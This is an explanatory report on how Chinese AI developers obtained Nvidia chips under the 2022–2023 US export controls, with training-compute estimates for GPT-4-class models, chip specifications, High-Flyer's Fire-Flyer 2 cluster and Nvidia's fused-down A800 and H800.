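# How Chinese AI labs obtained the chips to train GPT-4-class models, 2023–2024

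## The chips and computing time a GPT-4-class model required

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. In October 2023 it also barred the reduced versions that Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI training, had sold there in the meantime. Chinese companies nevertheless released "GPT-4-class" language models in 2024, without switching to Chinese chips. These models roughly matched GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released in March 2023, on common tests. Even in late 2025, Chinese developers trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank IFP.

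"Barred" is shorthand for requiring an export licence, a government permit to ship a listed product to a listed country or customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on applications and pursues violators. Its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), sets a presumption of denial for licences to ship the best chips to China, so for those chips the requirement works as a ban.

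Chinese labs had three main sources of chips that this ban did not reach. They could keep using A100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2020, that they had bought before October 2022. (BIS later defended the speed of the 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers.) Between the two rules, they could buy the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just within the first rule's limits. They could also rent chips in data centres abroad and use them remotely. Whether these supplies were enough depends on how much computing a GPT-4-class model requires.

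### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and the computer adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication.

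Almost all of this arithmetic consists of multiplying parameters by data and adding up the results, so two numbers are enough for a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, derives the 6 on its methods page, *Estimation*. To make a prediction, the computer performs 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds 4. If the developer runs the same text through the model several times, every pass counts towards D.

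Many Chinese models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so N has to be the number of active parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion operations per token, while the DeepSeek team's own figure is about 250 billion. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, the formula gives 2,430 billion, compared with the team's 2,448 billion. The formula's results are slightly low, partly because it leaves out the computation that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, but the error is small compared with the other uncertainties here.

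Turning C into time requires the size and speed of the cluster:

training time = C ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed, as listed on the manufacturer's data sheet, that a training run achieves. Runs fall short of the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and some break down. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large runs.

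Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second, performs 1,000 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 40% utilisation. It finishes the training in 500,000 seconds, a little under six days, and uses about 139,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). At 30% utilisation, the same job takes nearly eight days, or needs a third more chips to finish in the same time.

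### Why the chips must be linked

Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 300 times as much as the invented model. A single A100 at 40% utilisation would have needed about 5,300 years. Developers therefore divide the job among thousands of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that they usually put these chips in one large data centre, because communication over distance wastes time.

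Memory is a second reason to divide the work. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters. During training, the parameters and the running records needed to adjust them can take up 10.8 terabytes, while the larger version of the A100 holds only 80 gigabytes. The chips therefore have to split the model between them and keep exchanging intermediate results.

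How much they exchange depends on how the developer cuts the job up:

- In tensor parallelism, several chips split every layer of the model between them. They have to combine their partial results several times per layer, which requires very fast links with very little delay.
- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few whole layers and passes its output on to the next chip, as on an assembly line. The traffic is still heavy, though less so.
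- In data parallelism, complete copies of the model work on different text and only add up their corrections after each step. This needs the least communication.

Large training runs combine all three kinds of parallelism. Engineers use tensor parallelism among the chips inside one server, usually eight, where Nvidia's NVLink connections are fastest. They use data parallelism across the slower network between distant parts of the cluster. According to an account of GPT-4's training published on the investment platform LongPort (2023), OpenAI split each layer across 8 A100s and the stack of layers into 15 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 120 chips.

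The speed of these links, the interconnect, therefore matters as well as the speed of the chips, because a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data from other chips. Slower links lower utilisation but do not make training impossible, and a developer can recover some of the loss by arranging the work so that chips compute while data is in transit. This matters for the A800 and H800, because Nvidia reduced their interconnect speed.

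### What GPT-4 itself took

OpenAI has never disclosed how many chips or how much computing time GPT-4 required. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the hardware, training compute and model size, citing competition and safety. Everything below comes from people outside the company.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Patel and Nishball give nearly the same total, 2.15 × 10²⁵, and about 20,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. The July 2023 account on LongPort gives the same total and duration but around 25,000 A100s, at a utilisation of 32% to 36%. Both chip counts are possible, since the formula above gives a utilisation of 32% to 35% with 25,000 chips and 40% to 44% with 20,000, both within the usual range. The run took between 43 and 60 million GPU-hours.

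The agreement on the total is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI based its estimate on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, so the figures may well come from the same leaks. It labels the estimate low-precision, and its methods page uses GPT-4 as the example of a "speculative" estimate, meaning the true value could be up to 31 times higher or lower. The top of that range is hard to believe, since it would have required more than 600,000 A100s running for three months. About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a reasonable working figure, but a second significant digit would be unreliable.

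*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the final training run cost only about $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity. The owner can train later models on the same cluster, so chips bought before a ban remain valuable after it. The paper also estimates that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run.

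"GPT-4-class" refers to test results, not compute. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 92.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%, although OpenAI had included part of that test's practice set in GPT-4's training data.

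Western models that reached this level over the following year or so mostly used similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10²⁵. But better algorithms and data let later developers get the same scores with less compute. When Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores for models whose compute it already knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The scores of Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, suggested 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model had used 7.9 × 10²⁴. A Chinese lab in 2024 could thus train a GPT-4-class model with well under half of GPT-4's compute, so GPT-4's chip count is closer to the most a lab would have needed than to the minimum.

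The chips and computing time that GPT-4-class models required are long out of date as a measure of the frontier. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could already perform 23 such runs a month.

### The five chips

Five Nvidia chips appear repeatedly in accounts of how Chinese labs obtained computing power. In the table, speed is peak speed for 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second, and interconnect is NVLink bandwidth, in gigabytes per second. The A100 figures come from NVIDIA's data sheet, the A800 figures from Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, and the H20's speed and memory from Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*.

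| Chip | Released | 16-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Interconnect (GB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 600 | 4,992 |
| A800 | late 2022 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 400 | 4,992 |
| H100 | autumn 2022 | about 989 | 80 | 900 | about 15,800 |
| H800 | spring 2023 | about 989 | 80 | 400 | about 15,800 |
| H20 | early 2024 | 148 | 96 | 900 | about 2,370 |

The last column is total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in the US rules since October 2023. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The A100's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above BIS's main threshold of 4,800. The H100's is about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

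The formula includes bit length because chips process shorter numbers faster, though with more rounding error. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992, so a seller cannot change a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in another format. BIS counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as chip makers do, so anyone can calculate TPP from a data sheet. Data sheets often also list a doubled speed for data in which many of the numbers are zero, but TPP uses the lower speed.

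TPP does not measure interconnect speed. The A800 has the same TPP as the A100, and the H800 the same as the H100, although the H800's links are less than half as fast as the H100's. The 2022 rule had a separate test for interconnect, which BIS removed in 2023, as the National Law Review reported. Nvidia's designs followed the rules closely. The A800 and H800 kept their full 16-bit speed but had slower links. Nvidia designed the H20 after October 2023, keeping the fast links and cutting 16-bit speed to about 15% of the H100's.

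Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed. An A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100 by 16-bit speed, and an H20 as 0.15. A 90-day training run of GPT-4's size at 40% utilisation takes about 21,600 A100s, 6,800 H100s or 45,600 H20s. It takes as many H800s as H100s, plus enough extra to make up for any utilisation lost to the H800's slower links.

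## A100s bought before the October 2022 controls

The best-documented stock of A100s in China belonged to High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses machine learning to trade shares. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up the AI lab DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023. By then High-Flyer owned about 10,000 A100s. It had bought them before the United States restricted the chip, so the sale required no licence.

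### How a hedge fund came to own 10,000 A100s

In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu (2023) asked Liang why the fund had stockpiled so many chips. Liang answered that it had happened gradually, from one chip at first to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. The first few hundred were in a commercial data centre. When that could no longer meet the fund's needs, High-Flyer built its own server room.

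High-Flyer's last two steps were to build whole clusters. Fire-Flyer 1 had 1,100 chips and cost about 200 million yuan, and Fire-Flyer 2 had about 10,000 A100s and cost 1 billion yuan. Baptista's Reuters report, *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China's DeepSeek*, gives the same figures, citing the fund's website and WeChat posts. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Financial Times report of more than 1.2 billion yuan spent on two data centres, or roughly $180 million at the time, which matches the combined cost of the two clusters.

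At the same exchange rate, Fire-Flyer 2 cost about $150 million, or $15,000 per chip including the rest of the cluster. That is less than a fifth of the $800 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate for GPT-4's hardware, though Fire-Flyer 2 had 40% to 50% as many chips. It was still a lot for a hedge fund. China Securities Journal (2021) reported that Lingjun, another Chinese algorithmic trading fund, planned to spend 500 million yuan on recruitment and hardware combined in 2021, up from 200 to 300 million annually in earlier years.

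Baptista's claim that the first cluster also consisted of A100s is doubtful. Liang dates the first 1,000 chips to 2019, a year before Nvidia released the A100, and Yu describes High-Flyer as one of the first companies in the Asia-Pacific region to get A100s, in 2021. Only the 10,000 chips in Fire-Flyer 2 can safely be counted as A100s.

Sources also give different dates for the purchase:

- NSDPI's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from the University of Virginia, puts it in 2020.
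- Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, put it in 2021. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, has Liang starting to buy Nvidia chips by the thousand in that year.
- CSIS, also citing the Financial Times, writes that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022.

The best evidence is *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), written by the engineers who built the cluster, which dates its construction to 2021. Liang gives the same year. "By mid-2022" is only a latest possible date, so it does not conflict with this. An order in 2020 is also possible, since the online encyclopedia article *High Flyer* lists among its references a Chinese press headline about Fire-Flyer 2 from 29 January 2021. But NSDPI gives no source for the 2020 date, and it describes DeepSeek's V3 model as running mainly on A100s, although DeepSeek reported H800s. All of these dates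 fall before the first restriction on the A100, in late August 2022, so the difference hardly matters for the export controls.

Liang told Yu that the main motive was curiosity about what AI could do. He said a few chips would have been enough for trading alone. He compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play. OpenAI's GPT-3 made it clear in 2020 that progress would take a lot of computing power, but a year later most people still did not understand the investment. One of his business partners told the Financial Times, according to Fortune, that they had not taken his talk of a 10,000-chip cluster seriously.

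Liang gave this account while hiring for DeepSeek and looking for investors, so he had a reason to stress research over trading. CSIS puts more weight on the trading business, where firms routinely run their own data centres and work hard to make them faster. Liang does not mention export controls as a reason for buying early.

Liang regarded the chips as a fairly safe investment. When Yu suggested that they lost 20% of their value every year, Liang replied that the loss was smaller and that High-Flyer had sold old cards second-hand for good prices. He put electricity and maintenance at about 1% of the hardware cost per year, which is slightly low but plausible. An and colleagues report that the cluster used just over 3 megawatts. At an assumed 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about 16 million yuan a year, or 1.6% of a hardware cost of 1 billion yuan.

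### Cheap servers with weak links

Fire-Flyer 2 consisted of about 1,250 servers, or nodes, with eight A100s each. High-Flyer bought the A100 as a card that plugs into PCIe, the standard slot for add-on cards in ordinary servers. Nvidia also sold the A100 in its own server, the DGX-A100, where the chips are modules on a shared board and NVLink connects all eight at 600 GB/s. High-Flyer's cards had 40 GB of memory and at first no NVLink, so the eight chips in a node could exchange data only through the server's much slower PCIe connections.

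The links between nodes also had low bandwidth. Each node had a single 200-gigabit-per-second network card. That is 25 GB/s shared by eight chips, or about 3 GB/s each. A DGX-A100 has nine such cards.

High-Flyer also saved on switches. It divided the cluster into two zones of about 600 nodes each. Within a zone, two layers of switches gave the nodes full-speed paths to one another, but only a few cables ran between the zones. The scheduling software therefore let at most one job at a time span both zones, and placed it so that only one pair of nodes had to communicate between them. Every storage server connected to both zones, so all nodes could read the same data. The whole network needed 122 switches, compared with 1,320 for a cluster of 10,000 A100s in Nvidia's servers.

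An and colleagues compare the two designs:

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured 16-bit speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 220 | 263 |
| Relative speed | 83% | 100% |
| Relative price of a server | 60% | 100% |
| Power per server (watts) | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| Relative price of the cluster with its network | about 50% | 100% |

The 83% figure comes from a test of matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in training. It reflects the lower speed of the PCIe cards but not the time chips spend waiting for one another. The weak links between chips were therefore an additional handicap, which High-Flyer had to deal with in software.

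Its main tool for this was a program called HFReduce, which adds up the chips' corrections in data parallelism. Nvidia's standard software passes the data from chip to chip, so that each piece crosses the PCIe connections almost twice per chip. HFReduce works differently:

1. Each chip copies its corrections into the server's main memory.
2. The server's ordinary processor adds up the eight sets.
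3. The processors of the different servers combine their sums over the network.
4. Each server copies the total back to its chips.

Each piece of data now crosses PCIe only once in each direction. The A100's arithmetic units aren't involved in the copying, so they can continue with the next calculation while it happens. In tests on 16 to 1,440 chips, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s for Nvidia's software. Part of that gap was specific to High-Flyer's hardware, because the AMD processors in its servers lacked a feature that speeds up direct transfers between the chips and the network card. Training VGG16, an image recognition model, took half as long with HFReduce as with the standard tools.

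A second package, HaiScale, used HFReduce for data parallelism and added tools for splitting a model between chips. The eight chips in a node shared one network card, so in pipeline parallelism they would block one another if they all passed on their results at the same moment. HaiScale assigned them to different copies of the model so that they sent their data at different times.

### Adapting the cluster to language models

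These savings made sense for the models of 2021. An and colleagues note that most popular models then, including ResNet for images and BERT for text, had fewer than 1 billion parameters. A model of that size fits in one A100's memory, so a cluster needs only data parallelism, the form of parallelism that slow links hinder least. High-Flyer had learned from Fire-Flyer 1 what its own jobs required and saw no reason to pay for NVLink.

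High-Flyer also let outsiders use Fire-Flyer 2. *开始使用 hfai* (High-Flyer, 2022), an April 2022 guide, invited users to apply for an account and train their own models. By December 2022 the fund had tools for splitting a model between chips. *haiscale* (小杞, 2022) presented them on the fund's website with tests on GPT-2 Medium, a language model with only about 350 million parameters that OpenAI had released in 2019.

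Large language models required tensor parallelism, which needed faster links between chips. The engineers had left room in the servers for NVLink bridges, small connectors that join two neighbouring cards at 600 GB/s, and installed them when High-Flyer turned to language models. The bridges made tensor parallelism practical between two chips, compared with eight in a DGX-A100. They also raised HFReduce's speed to more than 10 GB/s, but NVLink faults made up 43% of all chip errors logged on the cluster over a year.

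An and colleagues conclude that the upgraded cluster met the needs of "early-stage" large language models and supported the training of DeepSeek's model series. They planned one network card per chip for their next cluster, which suggests that the old design had reached its limits.

### How long GPT-4's training would have taken

A simple calculation shows what 10,000 A100s were worth. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an A100's peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 35%, the cluster performs

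10,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 = 1.09 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

At 1.09 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second, a training run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 220 days. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 in 90 to 100 days with 20,000 to 25,000 A100s.

An and colleagues do not report utilisation for language models, but their test results allow an estimate of whether 35% is realistic for a cluster with such weak links. They trained LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on 512 chips. Each training step covered 4,096 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 8.4 million tokens, which takes 6 × 13 billion × 8.4 million = 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The step lasted 9.7 seconds. At peak speed, 512 A100s would have performed 1.55 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, so utilisation was about 42%. The same calculation gives about 24% on 640 chips for DeepSeekMoE-16B, an early DeepSeek mixture-of-experts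 model with 2.8 billion active parameters. GPT-4 reportedly also has this design, which is harder to run efficiently because the chips have to send tokens to whichever sub-network handles them.

The table shows training time in days for all three values. The last column uses the training compute of Qwen2.5 72B, which is closer to what a GPT-4-class model needed in 2024.

| Utilisation | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Qwen2.5 72B (7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |
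|---|---|---|
| 42% | 185 | 70 |
| 35% | 223 | 84 |
| 24% | 325 | 122 |

These times assume that all 10,000 chips work on one job without a break. A real run would take longer, partly because efficiency falls as a job spreads over more chips. When An and colleagues went from 64 chips to 512 with LLaMA-13B, each step became 6.6 times faster instead of 8 times, an efficiency of 82% (the paper gives 91%, which does not fit its own timings). For DeepSeekMoE-16B, efficiency was 93% at 320 chips and 76% at 640, both relative to 40 chips. The paper reports no language model test anywhere near 10,000 chips. A job of that size would also have to span both zones. Training GPT-4 within one zone, on about 4,800 chips, would have taken some 460 days at 35% utilisation.

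Memory is another obstacle. Patel and Nishball's figures suggest that GPT-4 would need 10.8 terabytes, which would fill 270 of High-Flyer's 40-gigabyte cards and leave no room for intermediate results. With tensor parallelism limited to pairs of chips, splitting the model across that many cards would require a very long pipeline, in which chips would often sit idle.

Hardware failures would have caused less delay, because the cluster saved the state of a training run every five minutes. A crash destroyed little work, although engineers still had to find and remove the faulty machine.

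High-Flyer also had other uses for the chips. Its *Empowered, Inspired and Enabled by AI* says that 96% of the cluster was in use in February 2022, so a GPT-4-sized run would have displaced nearly everything else for most of a year. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a whole development project takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the training run alone, which would lengthen the 220 days to between roughly nine months and two and a half years.

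Fire-Flyer 2 was poorly suited to replicating GPT-4 in 2022 or 2023. By 2024, better methods had reduced the compute required, and the same chips could in principle train a GPT-4-class model in about three months.

### Other owners, and what they trained

High-Flyer was unusual mainly because it was not a technology company. According to CSIS, only four other companies in China had as many of these chips in mid-2022, and all four were large technology firms. Yu, citing the Chinese business publication Caijing Eleven, likewise writes in May 2023 that no more than five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs, the type of chip that includes the A100. Yu's later profile, *Deepseek*, calls High-Flyer the only company outside big tech with 10,000 A100s. These counts agree, but they may all come from the same industry talk, and none comes with a list of names. An and colleagues mention a cluster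 of more than 10,000 GPUs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, without a purchase date.

If the count is right, the five firms together had at least 50,000 A100s, equivalent to 16,000 H100s. Universities, start-ups and cloud companies also had smaller stocks. Liang told Yu that some Chinese cloud companies had been slow to buy because their customers' demand was too scattered. That changed in 2022, when developers of self-driving cars wanted to rent machines for training and could pay for them.

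The most ambitious Chinese language model openly trained on A100s before the controls was GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and its spin-off Zhipu AI. The paper *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers trained the model on 96 of Nvidia's DGX-A100 servers, or 768 chips, from 6 May to 3 July 2022. It has 130 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, half English and half Chinese. By the usual formula, this took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.5% of GPT-4's compute. Fire-Flyer 2 could have done it in just over three days at 35% utilisation.

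GLM-130B scored 44.8% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-3 and far below GPT-4's 86.4%. When the controls arrived, Chinese companies owned many more A100s than their best-known language model had needed, and most of these companies did not yet have a use for the chips on the scale of GPT-4.

### The letters of August 2022

Restrictions on the A100 began six weeks before the October rule. On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the coming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia. The government can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. The requirement also covered systems containing these chips and any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both speed and interconnect. The stated reason was the risk of military use. Nvidia disclosed the notice in a securities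 filing of 31 August. Some accounts, including those of Baptista and NSDPI, date the ban to September 2022, when the news spread.

The requirement took effect at once, so Chinese customers had no notice period in which to stock up. Nvidia warned that it might lose about $400 million in sales to China that quarter. High-Flyer's whole cluster had cost $15,000 per chip. At that rate, $400 million would have paid for about 27,000 A100s, which gives a rough idea of how fast Chinese customers were buying just before the ban.

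The government softened the requirement within days, though mostly for Nvidia's own operations. In a second filing, on 1 September, Nvidia reported three authorisations. It could continue the exports and transfers needed to develop the H100, some of which was being done in China. It could make the exports needed to support American customers of the A100 until 1 March 2023. It could also process orders for both chips through its Hong Kong logistics centre until 1 September 2023. Some handling of A100s on Chinese territory therefore remained legal well into 2023, but Nvidia did not describe any of these authorisations as permission to sell the chips to Chinese companies.

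## The A800 and H800, sold legally from late 2022 to October 2023

The letter of August 2022 applied only to Nvidia. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule for all exporters, whose provisions on chips took effect on 21 October. Under the rule, as under the letter, a chip needed a licence for China only if its processing speed and its interconnect speed both reached the limits. Chip makers could therefore keep selling very fast chips in China if the interconnect was slow enough, and by November Nvidia had such a chip, the A800.

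### A limit on speed and a limit on links

The rule covered a chip that met both of these conditions:

- Its speed, by nearly the same measure as the later TPP, was 4,800 or more.
- Its transfer rate to and from other chips, adding up both directions and all connections except those to ordinary memory, was 600 GB/s or more.

Exporters had to use the highest figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, regardless of how the buyer meant to set up the chip. An A100 card without NVLink bridges, like those High-Flyer had bought, would therefore still have counted as a 600 GB/s chip. Servers containing a listed chip also needed a licence.

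| Chip | Speed (limit 4,800) | Interconnect in GB/s (limit 600) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Required |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not required |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Required |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Not required |

BIS evidently based both limits on the A100, which is 4% above the speed limit and exactly at the interconnect limit. A chip with interconnect below the limit could be any speed, so Nvidia could still sell Chinese companies the H800, which was more than three times as fast as the A100, when it could no longer sell them the A100.

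Chips like the A800 fell into a lower category that required a licence only for export to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. The rule also restricted supplies for supercomputers in China and tightened controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on a US blacklist. But an ordinary Chinese internet company or AI lab could still buy as many A800s as Nvidia would sell it.

The interconnect condition kept the rule from covering Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that exceeds the speed threshold of 4,800. Fast links are a reasonable sign that a chip is meant for training large models, but making them a necessary condition was a mistake, because a manufacturer can slow down the links and leave the rest of the chip unchanged.

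### How Nvidia made the chips so quickly

Nvidia could do this within weeks because of how chip makers deal with manufacturing defects. The A100 is very large, at 826 square millimetres. *All In*, an analysis by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, shows with an example how size lowers yield. A 12-inch silicon wafer holds 66 A100s. If the wafer has 20 random defects and each one ruins a chip, 46 good chips are left, a yield of 70%. The same wafer holds 600 phone processors an eighth of the size, and 20 defects leave a yield of 97%.

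Chip designers build in spare parts and ways to disconnect faulty ones so that they don't have to throw away nearly a third of these expensive chips. According to CSIS, Nvidia's chips contain tiny electrical fuses that the company can blow after manufacture to switch off a defective component. The chip still works, though perhaps a little more slowly. Industry sources confirmed to CSIS that Nvidia made the A800 in the same way. It blew fuses in A100s to reduce their interconnect speed, which required no new design and left the parts that do the arithmetic unchanged.

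Using a fuse also kept the chips outside the 2022 rule, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 GB/s. A software limit that a customer could remove would not have been enough. Nvidia told The Verge in November 2022 that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit.

The H800 took slightly more work. CSIS describes it as a minor re-engineering of the H100 in response to the controls. It came out in spring 2023, about half a year after the H100. According to Rhodium Group, Intel also released a reduced version of its Gaudi2 AI chip within months of the rule, and AMD was considering versions of its MI250 and MI300 for China.

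### What officials had expected

Government sources told CSIS that the officials who wrote the rule knew it would block the A100 and the coming H100, and expected Chinese customers to have to use the V100, a much slower Nvidia chip from 2017. The officials realised that Nvidia might develop a chip for China that exceeded only one of the limits, but they assumed this would take several years, as a new AI chip usually does. They did not know that Nvidia could modify chips it had already made.

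The officials did not know about a common practice, since nearly every maker of advanced chips designs for defects in a similar way. A commenter on the 2022 rule complained that BIS had stopped asking industry for technical advice before publishing rules, although the government did not fully understand the technology and supply chains involved. BIS replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, but that the security concerns called for speed. More consultation might have revealed the fuses, but Nvidia might not have volunteered the information, since it stood to sell billions of dollars' worth of chips if the officials did not ask.

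Former officials told CSIS that by December 2022 it was clear inside the government that the policy could not have its intended effect on Chinese AI while sales of the A800 and its successor continued. These are anonymous recollections from more than two years later, and the officials may well remember realising this earlier than they did. But the date is plausible, because Nvidia had publicly confirmed in November that it was selling a chip designed around the limits, and the chip's data sheet showed the same arithmetic speed as the A100.

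The behaviour of Chinese buyers is better evidence that the reduced chips were good enough. CSIS cites reporting by the technology news site The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling of AI chips while the A800 and H800 were on sale. By early 2024, a few months after those sales ended, industry sources described large operations smuggling H100s. The slower links hampered training, but evidently not enough to make the original chips worth smuggling.

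### How many chips reached China

Nobody has published the number of A800s and H800s that Nvidia delivered to China. The most solid figure is Nvidia's revenue, because a company records revenue when it supplies the goods, which may be long after the order. CSIS puts Nvidia's disclosed sales to China at more than $9 billion between 31 October 2022 and 31 October 2023, dates which cover nearly the whole period in which the two chips were legal.

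The $9 billion overstates AI chip sales because it includes products that few people use for AI. It is also based on customers' billing addresses, so it may include some chips that ended up outside China and omit some that went to China but were billed to another country. CSIS reports that in a later year, Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing location but only 2% by shipping location.

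*Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, late October 2023) says that Nvidia had shipped "hundreds of thousands" of A800s and H800s to China. It doesn't explain the basis for this claim, but the claim is consistent with the $9 billion in revenue. Press reports from that summer imply a price of about $10,000 per A800. At that price, 200,000 chips would have cost $2 billion and 500,000 would have cost $5 billion, which leaves room in the $9 billion for more expensive H800s and for products unrelated to AI. Dividing the entire $9 billion by $10,000 gives an upper bound of 900,000 chips.

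On the lowest reading of "hundreds of thousands", Nvidia delivered 200,000 chips. That would have been enough for nine clusters if all were A800s, or 29 if all were H800s, with each cluster able to train a model of GPT-4's size in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The true mix is unknown, and the chips' slower links would reduce both numbers somewhat.

### Orders are not deliveries

The price of $10,000 per A800 comes from an August 2023 Financial Times report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. According to Malay Mail's (2023) summary of that report, the four companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, for delivery in 2023, and another $4 billion worth of AI chips for delivery in 2024. The $5 billion total is the best-known figure from the period and also the most confusing, because only $1 billion of it was for chips due in 2023.

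Nvidia responded to the report with a general comment that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centre equipment and often order many months ahead, according to Yicai's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*. The comment neither confirms the figures nor gives reason to doubt them.

*Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had completed its 2023 Chinese orders by the end of October. According to the report, Nvidia might have to cancel orders for 2024 worth more than $5 billion from Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and other large companies. (Lim's opening sentence places the threatened deliveries in 2023, which contradicts the rest of the article.) The amount is higher than the $4 billion in the August report, perhaps because the companies had ordered more since then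 or because the two newspapers counted different customers.

If both reports are right, the 100,000 A800s arrived, but most of the chips ordered for 2024 did not. Nvidia had tried to deliver some of the 2024 orders early, but Lim does not report how many it shipped.

The 100,000 A800s had about the same total arithmetic speed as 31,500 H100s. An equal split would have given each of the four companies 25,000 chips, the higher of the two counts reported for GPT-4, so one year's orders of the slower legal chip could have supported four training runs of that size at once. The companies probably did not split them equally, and they also needed chips for recommendation systems and other services. The $1 billion also excludes H800s, sales to other customers and anything Nvidia delivered in late 2022, so total deliveries must have been considerably larger.

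### The October 2023 rule

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a new test, explaining that some chips left out of the 2022 rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it covered. BIS was concerned that these chips could be used to train models for military purposes, such as guiding hypersonic missiles, choosing targets and carrying out cyberattacks.

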